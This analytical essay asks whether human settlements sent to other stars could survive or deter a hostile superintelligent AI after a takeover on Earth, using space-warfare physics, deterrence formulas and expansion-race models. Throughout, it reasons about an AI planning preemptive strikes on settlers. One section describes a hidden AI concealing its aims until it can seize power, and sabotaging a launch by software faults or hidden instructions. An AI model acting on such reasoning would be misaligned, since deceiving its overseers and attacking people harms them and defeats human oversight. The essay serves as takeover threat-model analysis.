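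A settled seed would hardly trouble an AI that had spread its machines around the Sun. If the AI's solar collectors covered a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit, and each hit destroyed a square kilometre of them, the settlers would need nearly three million billion hits to destroy 1%. To do that much damage, they would need an industry comparable to the AI's own. They would also have to protect their computers from an opponent much more intelligent than they were. A settlement could hardly do either without machines close to superintelligence. Building such machines is most likely to make the settlers safe, but it would also give the AI its strongest reason to attack them.

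A small group might be able to do enormous damage. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) lists dangers that could start at one star and destroy a civilization spread across a galaxy, including hostile replicating probes and vacuum decay, a form of the vacuum collapse described earlier. Probes don't need to be superintelligent to copy themselves, and vacuum decay would destroy both its makers and the AI, however many stars the AI controlled.

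In a comment on the post, Toby Ord gives a simple model of such dangers. Each century, each planet has a 10% chance of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone everywhere. Having a few planets helps, because survivors on one can resettle the others. Beyond about six, each new planet adds more danger than protection. With a million planets, the chance of total destruction is about 63% per century.

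An independent human settlement would put the AI at risk without protecting it, since the settlers would not restore the AI if it died. A settlement with a one-in-a-million chance per century of destroying everything would have about a 63% chance of doing so within 100 million years. An AI planning that far ahead would have a strong reason to act, provided that a weapon capable of such destruction was possible. JordanStone puts the chance that vacuum decay, one such weapon, is possible at 50%, based on a survey. Finnveden replies that the survey asked whether vacuum decay could happen in principle, and that it gave a much lower chance that anyone could cause it.

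Without a weapon of this kind, the AI could protect itself by staying stronger than any attacker. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* proposes that a defender should control enough resources to beat any weapon built from the rest. The piece concerns friendly AIs that stay on Earth while a hostile one escapes into space and builds, for example, a laser with a beam wider than the planet. If humans were the ones who escaped, an AI that had occupied the stars around their settlement would probably control enough resources without attacking the settlement. A commenter adds that a giant laser would be a thin, wide structure that one projectile might wreck.

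### Attack and defence between stars

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge imagines a war between two equally advanced civilizations that control separate galaxies about 2.5 million light-years apart. He concludes that an attacker would have to use far more energy than a prepared defender. In a 2026 video for the organization 80,000 Hours, Wiblin explains this analysis and describes attacks by lasers, fast projectiles and invasion fleets. All three work differently over the much shorter distances between neighbouring stars.

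A laser gives no warning, because nothing can arrive before its light. But the beam spreads. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge's physics, gives the radius of the spot as

1.22 × wavelength × distance / width of the laser's mirror

A beam of infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre, focused by a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide, would have a radius of about 29 million kilometres after 2.5 million light-years, but only 230 kilometres after 20 light-years. The AI could therefore aim at a planet around a nearby star and widen the beam to cover it. A billionth of the Sun's output, spread over one side of an Earth-sized planet, would add more than twice the light Earth gets from the Sun, and the heat would kill settlers on the ground.

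Settlers in space could dodge the beam. The AI would see their habitat where it was 20 years ago, and the beam would take another 20 years to arrive. Over those 40 years, a habitat that changed its orbital speed by just one metre per second could end up more than a million kilometres from its predicted position. Finnveden similarly argues against JordanStone that an attacker has to concentrate a great deal of energy on a tiny target, which the defender can prevent by moving the target unpredictably.

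A projectile can steer towards a moving habitat, but it arrives later than the light from its launch. If the settlers see the launch, the warning they get is

distance × (1/speed − 1)

with distance in light-years and speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Wiblin's example of a projectile crossing 2.5 million light-years at 90% of the speed of light gives the defender roughly 250,000 years. From 20 light-years away, the settlers would have about two years. At extreme speeds the warning almost disappears. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a vessel so close to the speed of light that its signals arrive only 0.15 seconds before it does. But heat and dust would probably destroy a projectile long before it reached such a speed.

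If the settlers missed the launch of an attacking probe, they might have only 12 to 24 hours' warning, or less if the attacker had tried to hide it. Korhonen estimates that a telescope like Hubble could in theory detect a large probe approaching at 12% of the speed of light when it was 10 to 20 times the distance from Earth to the Sun away.

The defenders could deflect the projectile instead of destroying it, by heating one side with a laser so that vaporizing material pushed it off course. According to the anonymous critique, this would be harder than Millidge suggests. By its estimate, the defenders would need about 10²⁰ joules to turn a million-tonne projectile moving at 90% of the speed of light away from a target 100 kilometres across, if they had about 4,000 seconds. But launching that projectile would take more than a million times as much energy, so the defenders would still have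 a large advantage.

By the same figures, a one-tonne projectile would take 25 gigawatts to deflect, as much as 25 large power stations produce. Pushing it clear of a whole planet would take about 64 times more. A settlement that started with one megawatt would need decades to reach even the lower figure:

| Power | Years after landing | What the settlement could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | 0 | Keep a small crew alive |
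| 25 gigawatts | 73 | Deflect one projectile from a small habitat |
| 1.6 terawatts | 103 | Deflect one projectile from an Earth-sized planet |
| 20 terawatts | 121 | Match humanity's present energy use |
| 3.8 × 10¹⁴ terawatts | 342 | Use all the light of a Sun-like star |

These numbers are optimistic, because the settlers would also have to find the projectile, hit it from a light-hour away and overcome any course corrections it made. The settlement would be almost defenceless for its first several decades.

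Invasion fleets seem to be the weakest weapon in the space war Millidge describes. An extract in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) notes that the ships, like an arriving seed, would be easy to see while they braked and would then face a defender with its whole industry close at hand. This would favor a seed that had already settled. But if the AI's machines reached the star first, the seed would be the invader, and it would have no reinforcements.

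*Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) models fights between a planet's occupants and new arrivals with a simple equation, in which each side suffers losses in proportion to the other side's numbers and fighting effectiveness. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. In the earlier example of a star 20 light-years away, the AI's probe arrived 110 years before the seed. If the probe doubled its machines every five years, it would have about four million times as many by the time the seed arrived. A seed that brought as many machines as the probe had started with would need weapons nearly 18 trillion times as effective to have an even chance. Real battles don't follow the equation exactly, but better tactics would not close a gap that large.

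Millidge also makes an exception for young civilizations, which an attacker could destroy with far fewer resources than mature ones. The anonymous critic objects that Millidge's conclusion is circular because he assumes the two sides are equal. This is the most important objection for the seeds, because the AI would be far more powerful than a new settlement.

JordanStone thinks attack would win even between mature civilizations, and can't think of a defence against replicating probes that study a defender's weapons and redesign themselves to beat them. JordanStone acknowledges that this is a minority view and that defence might have the advantage until a civilization can use all of its star's energy. Finnveden gives attack less than a 50% chance of having the advantage, but notes that the argument about moving targets is only one consideration. I think that argument supports Finnveden's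 view for a settlement that has already spread through its system, but only weakly for one that still consists of a few buildings.

### Burning the prize

Even an attacker that could win might gain nothing. Sandberg assumes in his races that nobody takes resources another group has claimed, because a mature species could turn matter directly into energy and waste it rather than let an invader have it. The invader would then have lost the resources it used to get there. Sandberg makes an exception for invaders with goals other than resources.

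This exception covers any AI that attacks because it fears the settlers. If they destroyed everything they owned, including the machines that made them dangerous, they would achieve much of what the AI wanted. Their threat to do this could only deter an AI that wanted the star.

Even against that AI, the threat would have to be enormous. The AI would need so little energy to reach the star that it would still come out ahead unless the settlers destroyed nearly everything the star could ever supply. A young settlement couldn't do that. It could refuse to collect the starlight, but that light would escape into space anyway, and the AI could start collecting starlight when it arrived.

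Fighting can also ruin what the two sides are fighting over. In the model in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021), the harder an attacker fights, the less the territory it hopes to win is worth, which strengthens the defender's position. Farmland and factories can lose value this way, but an attack that destroyed every habitat orbiting a star would not reduce the star's light. The settlers would benefit from this effect only once most of the system's value lay in things that they had built and the AI could use.

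### Could the settlers deter an attack?

In his paper, Korhonen asks whether an alien civilization would destroy humanity because humanity might become dangerous later. He says his arguments also apply between colonies and their home worlds, which makes them relevant to settled seeds. His central claim is that an attacker must be almost certain of success, while a defender only needs to be able to do some serious damage in return.

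He lists four things that must all go right. The attacker must identify the important targets, hit them, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and have no other civilization take revenge. The chance of punishment is then

1 − (identified × hit × destroyed × no avengers)

If the attacker is 95% sure of each, it has an 18.5% chance of facing retaliation. At 90%, the chance is 34%. Korhonen suggests, based on studies of nuclear strategy, that the threat of losing 1% to 10% of everything might deter an attack.

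He also argues that a civilization too strong to fear retaliation would have nothing to fear from the victim either, and so no reason to attack. This leaves out the case that matters most for seeds, in which the AI is safe from the settlers today but might not be in 500 years. It could attack while it was still safe. If it was 99.9% sure of each condition against a newly landed crew, the formula would give only a 0.4% chance of retaliation. The formula also omits the risk of leaving the settlers alone. An AI that expected something worse from doing so would not be deterred by an 18.5% chance of retaliation.

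Korhonen's other difficulties for the attacker apply better here. One is that the attacker's information is old. In the earlier example, the probe found a settlement 60 years older than the one the AI had seen. If the settlers' strength doubled every five years, they would be about 4,000 times stronger than they had looked. They might also hide their abilities. Korhonen imagines a 16th-century invader who sees sailing boats off a modern beach resort and decides that his war galleon has nothing to fear. If the AI had found the builders' records, though, it would know roughly what the seed had carried.

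An attack may also leave survivors or witnesses. Korhonen points out that the most likely witnesses are other branches of the victim's species. If several seeds had settled different stars, an attack on one would give the rest a reason to arm themselves or strike back. But they would probably know about the takeover on Earth already, so the AI might have little goodwill left to lose.

Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, studies how much unseen witnesses should matter to an agent that wants only to survive. The agent has located a neighbour and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither, but does not know who else is nearby. Ten of the sixteen earlier treatments Dam examined assume that the agent knows all the players.

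In one example, the neighbour is certain to keep attacking. Over three steps, the agent expects to survive for 2.63 of them if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. Dam proves that striking is guaranteed to remain the better choice only if the agent puts the chance of an unseen party getting involved at 44.5% or less. Above that limit, restraint is better under some beliefs about what that party would do. When the agent plans for about 200 steps, the limit falls to 3.9%, because an unseen helper or enemy has more time to affect the outcome.

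A patient AI could never be certain that it had found every seed and every alien, so this is a real reason for doubt, but it protects the settlers only weakly. A belief that unseen parties would punish a strike or reward mercy favours restraint, but an AI that thought they would do neither, or would despise weakness, could still strike. Dam's agent cares only about how long it survives, whereas a paperclip-maker might accept some risk to itself to make more paperclips.

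### Why an AI that feared them would come early

An attack would become more difficult as the settlement grew. In the first few decades, a single projectile might be enough. By the time the settlers used all the light of their star, we estimate that they could in principle deflect about 15 million billion one-tonne projectiles at once. The AI would have to launch more than that to overwhelm them, and accelerating that many to 90% of the speed of light would take about 150 years of the Sun's entire output, even with a perfectly efficient launcher.

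The impatient AI described earlier would never spend 150 years of sunlight on an attack while it had only one star, because it values the Sun's whole future at about 100 years of present output. If it didn't strike early, it would have missed its chance. The patient AI might still attack, because it stood to lose 1% of a billion years of sunlight. Using 150 years of sunlight would be worthwhile if the attack reduced the chance of that loss by more than about one in 70,000. An AI that had meanwhile taken 80,000 stars could launch the same attack with about 16 hours of their combined output.

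But by then an attack might no longer remove the danger. A mature settlement could have launched seeds of its own, or scattered habitats far from its star, which would survive the destruction of its home system. It might also have lasers that could burn the AI's collectors without warning. If defence between mature systems is as strong as Millidge thinks, the settlers might keep their star indefinitely. Forethought's essay describes this as possible for whoever holds a star system at that stage.

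Korhonen compares aliens who might be watching Earth with the United States between 1945 and the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. The aliens could probably do terrible damage now, but humanity gets closer every year to being able to retaliate. In 1954 a Joint Chiefs of Staff study group was still proposing to start a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten American territory, but the United States waited and the opportunity passed.

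An AI that took the commitment problem into account would want to avoid that position. Its easiest targets would be seeds in flight or starting to brake, followed by settlements in their first decades. Korhonen thinks an old, hostile civilization would already have placed automated sentinels around most stars, because waiting for its victims to develop technology would be a deeply flawed strategy. This is another reason for the AI to post probes at nearby stars.

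The settlers would therefore be in the most danger while they had done nothing threatening but could not prove that they never would. Growing faster would shorten this period but also make them easier to see.

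## Would launching seeds speed up the AI's expansion?

An AI that feared a human settlement would want to reach it early, and the machines it sent might go on to take other stars. Launching the seeds would then cause the AI to reach everyone else in its way sooner. How much sooner depends on how fast the AI would have expanded without the launch.

### The pace without seeds

An AI that values distant galaxies has some reason to hurry, because about three of them slip out of reach every year. But roughly 20 billion remain, so Ord counts a year's delay as a loss of only about one part in five billion. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of them, and waiting a billion years about 20%. Ord asks whether there is cause to rush and answers "Not really". A year's wait would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster, or the launch more likely to succeed, by even one part in five billion.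 (If dark energy is fading, the loss could be smaller still.)

Stars also burn whether or not anyone uses their light. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that each second of delay in colonizing our local supercluster of galaxies loses about 10²⁹ potential human lives if computers simulate the people, and more than ten trillion if the people are biological. An AI that wanted chess games could count lost games in the same way. Yet Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants to maximize the number of good lives should care more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so cutting the risk of never colonizing them by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For the AI, the matching risks are that a rival defeats it or that it botches its own expansion.

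The AI would also gain by waiting for faster craft. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, worked out how long travellers caught in the incentive trap should wait, and found that one departure date beats all the others. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* restates this wait calculation. If speeds double every h years, and the trip would take τ years at today's speed, then travellers who wait t years will arrive after a total of

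t + τ / 2^(t/h)

years. If speeds double every 15 years, which is roughly the historical rate, and the trip would take 100 years today, the best plan is to wait 33 years and arrive 22 years after that. Once a trip takes less than about 22 years, waiting no longer helps.

Kennedy warns travellers not to wait for a breakthrough, arguing in a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams that one discovery is unlikely to change the overall rate of growth by much. This seems less true of a superintelligence, which might make many discoveries in its first few years. If its craft could travel at 0.1% of the speed of light at first, and their speed doubled every year, launching later would mean arriving sooner as long as the trip took more than about a year and a half. Every trip to another star would take longer than that, so the AI would wait until its craft approached the speed of light and could no longer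 improve much. They would reach half the speed of light after about nine years.

Economic growth at home is another reason to wait. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a race to settle the stars and finds, under several assumptions, that colonists should not leave until their economy's growth starts to slow. While the economy is still growing quickly, a short delay lets them send many more probes.

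After that, energy would hardly limit the AI. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to start colonizing the entire reachable universe. An AI that wanted to colonize other stars might therefore be expanding at close to its maximum speed within a few decades of the takeover, and seeds could do little to speed it up. They would matter more to an AI that had some reason to wait or to stay in the solar system.

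None of these works discusses people fleeing from an AI, and nobody seems to have published an argument that launching seeds would make an AI expand sooner. The four possibilities below are inferences from work on other races. The AI might claim stars before the settlers could, send interceptors that settled where they landed, or replace an efficient plan with a wasteful one. If it had not yet taken over, it might act sooner.

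### Claiming stars before the settlers do

Suppose the AI plans to spend 1,000 years on projects at home before it sends anything to other stars. At the start of that period, a seed leaves for a star 20 light-years away at 10% of the speed of light, so it will arrive in 200 years. If the AI waits as planned, then travels at half the speed of light, it will arrive 840 years after the settlers. By then they could be using all of the star's light and be very hard to remove. If the AI instead sends a probe at the same speed 50 years after the seed leaves, the probe will arrive 110 years before the settlers and 950 years earlier than the AI had planned to reach that star.

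Launching seeds could speed up the AI's expansion only if the AI could reach other stars sooner than it had planned. If it was already sending probes everywhere as fast as it could, a seed would at most lead it to reach the settlers' star sooner and another star later, without speeding up the expansion as a whole.

Even an AI that had planned to wait before expanding would need to hurry only to the nearby stars. It could send a hundred probes to cover every star within 20 light-years and still wait the full 1,000 years before expanding into the rest of the galaxy.

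### Interceptors that settle

A scout that hits a seed in flight destroys itself, so it can't settle another star. A probe that waits at the seed's destination has to build what it needs from local material, so it can probably build more probes too. The AI would then have a base at another star long before it had planned, and could reach more stars from there.

The AI might not want its interceptors to multiply. Ord points out that the values of a civilization spread across space may drift until its outposts no longer pursue its original aims. A young AI that had not worked out how to keep its copies loyal would face the same risk. Suppose sending out self-copying probes too early adds a one-in-a-million chance that they turn on the AI and take everything. If the AI hopes to own 20 billion galaxies, that is an expected loss of 20,000 galaxies. A seed with a one-in-a-million chance of taking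 1% of those galaxies is an expected loss of only 200. The AI would do better to send simple weapons that cannot copy themselves, so the chase would not speed up its expansion.

Seeds could make the most difference to an AI that had no other reason to expand beyond the Solar System. Instrumental convergence suggests that such AIs are uncommon, but one example would be a chess-playing AI that values only games played in the Solar System and sees no danger from outside. Without seeds, it might never leave. Once a seed has left, the settlers' descendants might threaten its games, so it has a reason to send guards after them. If it can't be sure that it has found every seed, the guards have to check other stars too, and keep checking in case the settlers have moved. They could end up occupying the whole galaxy, like the probes Olson describes for keeping the universe empty.

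Launching seeds would speed up the AI's expansion only if the AI cares about the distant future and doubts that it has caught every seed. If it destroyed them all near home and knew that it had, it could go back to what it was doing before. If it was already worried about aliens, it would probably have sent guards out even without the seeds.

### Burning the stars to win them

A race could also push the AI to waste much of what it hoped to gain. A 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium describes two civilizations that begin expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians turn stars into happy lives, while the Locusts care only about expanding as quickly as possible. The post's question is how much of the universe would become worthwhile lives and how much the colonists would burn to go slightly faster. An AI that wanted to use the stars for chess games instead of happy lives would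 see itself as the Eudaimonians, and it might see fast-spreading settlers as the Locusts.

Hanson's paper describes how a race to colonize space could use up a great deal of resources. He assumes that colonies have varied goals and act independently, that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, and that the race lasts long enough for the fastest colonists to pull ahead. Under these assumptions, the colonists at the front are those who give up everything else to stay there. They put all their growth into replacing probes lost in flight, so on average only one of the probes launched from each star survives to settle another. Colonists who fall behind rush to catch up and build nothing lasting. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

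A few seeds would probably not set off a race to colonize space. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate, and a single AI whose copies share its goals would be extremely well coordinated. The settlers would be outsiders, but his model requires many competing colonies, and they would be only one group. The danger would be greater if the goals of the AI's copies also diverged and the copies began racing each other.

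Sandberg doubts that expanding quickly has to use up many resources. Hanson's colonists make many short hops, so competition can shape them over many generations, whereas probes that fly directly to distant galaxies go through only a few. Extra speed also doesn't require a very large territory. Launching the same probes with 100 million times the energy they would have at 87% of the speed of light means collecting resources from a region only 464 times as wide. Dust and heat would probably make going faster pointless long before that. Sandberg does allow that two rivals already at the speed limit might keep sending extra probes to improve their chances.

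In a simple model of a contest for a star, the AI would spend far less against weak settlers than against an equal rival. Suppose that each side's chance of getting the star equals its share of the total effort, and that effort uses up resources the side could have kept. Two equal rivals would each spend a quarter of the star's value, wasting half of it between them. If the settlers can spend only a trillionth of that value, the AI's best reply is to spend about a millionth.

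The AI would have even less reason to rush its whole expansion. Suppose it could launch probes to every galaxy within reach now, at 98% of the speed of light, or wait 1,000 years and launch them at 98.1%. If the probes maintain their speed, the volume they can reach grows with the cube of that speed, so the faster probes would reach about 0.3% more galaxies, or 58 million. Waiting would put about 3,000 out of reach, so without seeds the AI would clearly wait.

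If a seed used those 1,000 years to grow, its settlers might hold a single star by the end. If waiting also gave them a one-in-a-million chance of eventually taking 1% of everything from the AI, the AI would lose about 200 more galaxies on average. Launching now would therefore save about 3,200 galaxies but give up 58 million. The AI would launch now only if it thought waiting gave the settlers about a 30% chance of taking that 1%. Even then, it could send a few probes after the seed and launch the rest later.

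An AI that planned to use its resources in the far future would have more to lose from a long fight. Erasing information takes less energy in colder surroundings, and Ord explains that the same energy might support a trillion times as much computation in 500 billion years, though other researchers have questioned the strategy of waiting. Sandberg warns that early conflicts could waste nearly all the value of the resources they consume. This AI would want to claim stars early and then leave them alone, so it would have a particular reason to deal with settlers before they could resist.

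### Would a hidden AI act sooner?

An AI might hide its aims while it waited for a better chance to seize power. Each seed launched in the meantime would be another it later had to chase or tolerate, so launches could give it a reason to act early.

Suppose the AI has an 85% chance of success if it acts now and a 90% chance if it waits two years. Acting now would lower its expected gain by 5% of the value of success. If each seed has a one-in-a-million chance of reducing that value by 1%, more than five million seeds would have to leave during those two years to make acting early worthwhile. A few small craft full of frozen embryos would have almost no effect on its decision.

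A seed carrying an advanced AI, built by people who already suspected the hidden AI, might be far more dangerous to it. If the hidden AI thought this seed had a 20% chance of depriving it of half of everything, stopping the launch could justify acting early. An ordinary seed could also prompt it to act early if waiting would hardly improve its chances, for instance because its developers were about to discover its plans. But then it would probably have acted around then anyway.

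The AI might also be able to interfere quietly, by delaying the launch with a software fault or hiding instructions in the seed's computers. If the builders used a copy of the same AI to run the craft, it might even welcome the launch, because people would be carrying it to another star before it had taken over its first planet. That would speed up its expansion more directly than any chase.

### Who would pay for the hurry?

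If launches made a hidden AI act sooner, people on Earth would have less time to discover it or make it safe, but the AI would also be less ready. In the example above, acting two years early raises its chance of failing from 10% to 15%. A failed takeover could serve as a warning, though it might also kill a great many people.

After a takeover, haste could endanger people whom the AI would otherwise have spared. Greenblatt estimates that sparing them would lose the AI very little, but this assumes that a short delay hardly matters, which may not hold in a close race. The launches could also be deadly. If the AI launched the earlier example's thousand wasteful probes from the ground within a year, their waste heat would be more than one and a half times the sunlight Earth receives, enough to kill nearly everyone. An AI that could wait to build its launchers in space would avoid this, and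 when a seed has a lead of several decades, a few more years would rarely change the outcome of the chase. Even so, the people who sent the seed would have imposed some risk on everyone left behind.

The AI's response to one seed would also endanger others. Once it had stationed probes around nearby stars to catch the first seed, later seeds would find those stars occupied, as would any that had left earlier and were still on their way, even if the AI had never known about them. A group that launched a large, conspicuous craft could ruin the chances of another group that had secretly sent a small one.

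The effect of seeds on other civilizations depends on whether the AI would have expanded anyway. Suppose another civilization, 3 billion light-years away, starts expanding today, and both it and the AI travel at half the speed of light. If the AI started on the same day, the other civilization would end up with about 1.4 billion galaxies, by Olson's formula for the border between them and Ord's figure for the density of galaxies. If seeds made the AI start 100 years earlier, the other civilization would lose about 18 of those galaxies. If the AI would never have left the Solar System without the seeds, the other civilization would lose about 800 million galaxies, more than a third of what it could otherwise have had. Younger civilizations that had not yet left their planets could lose everything.
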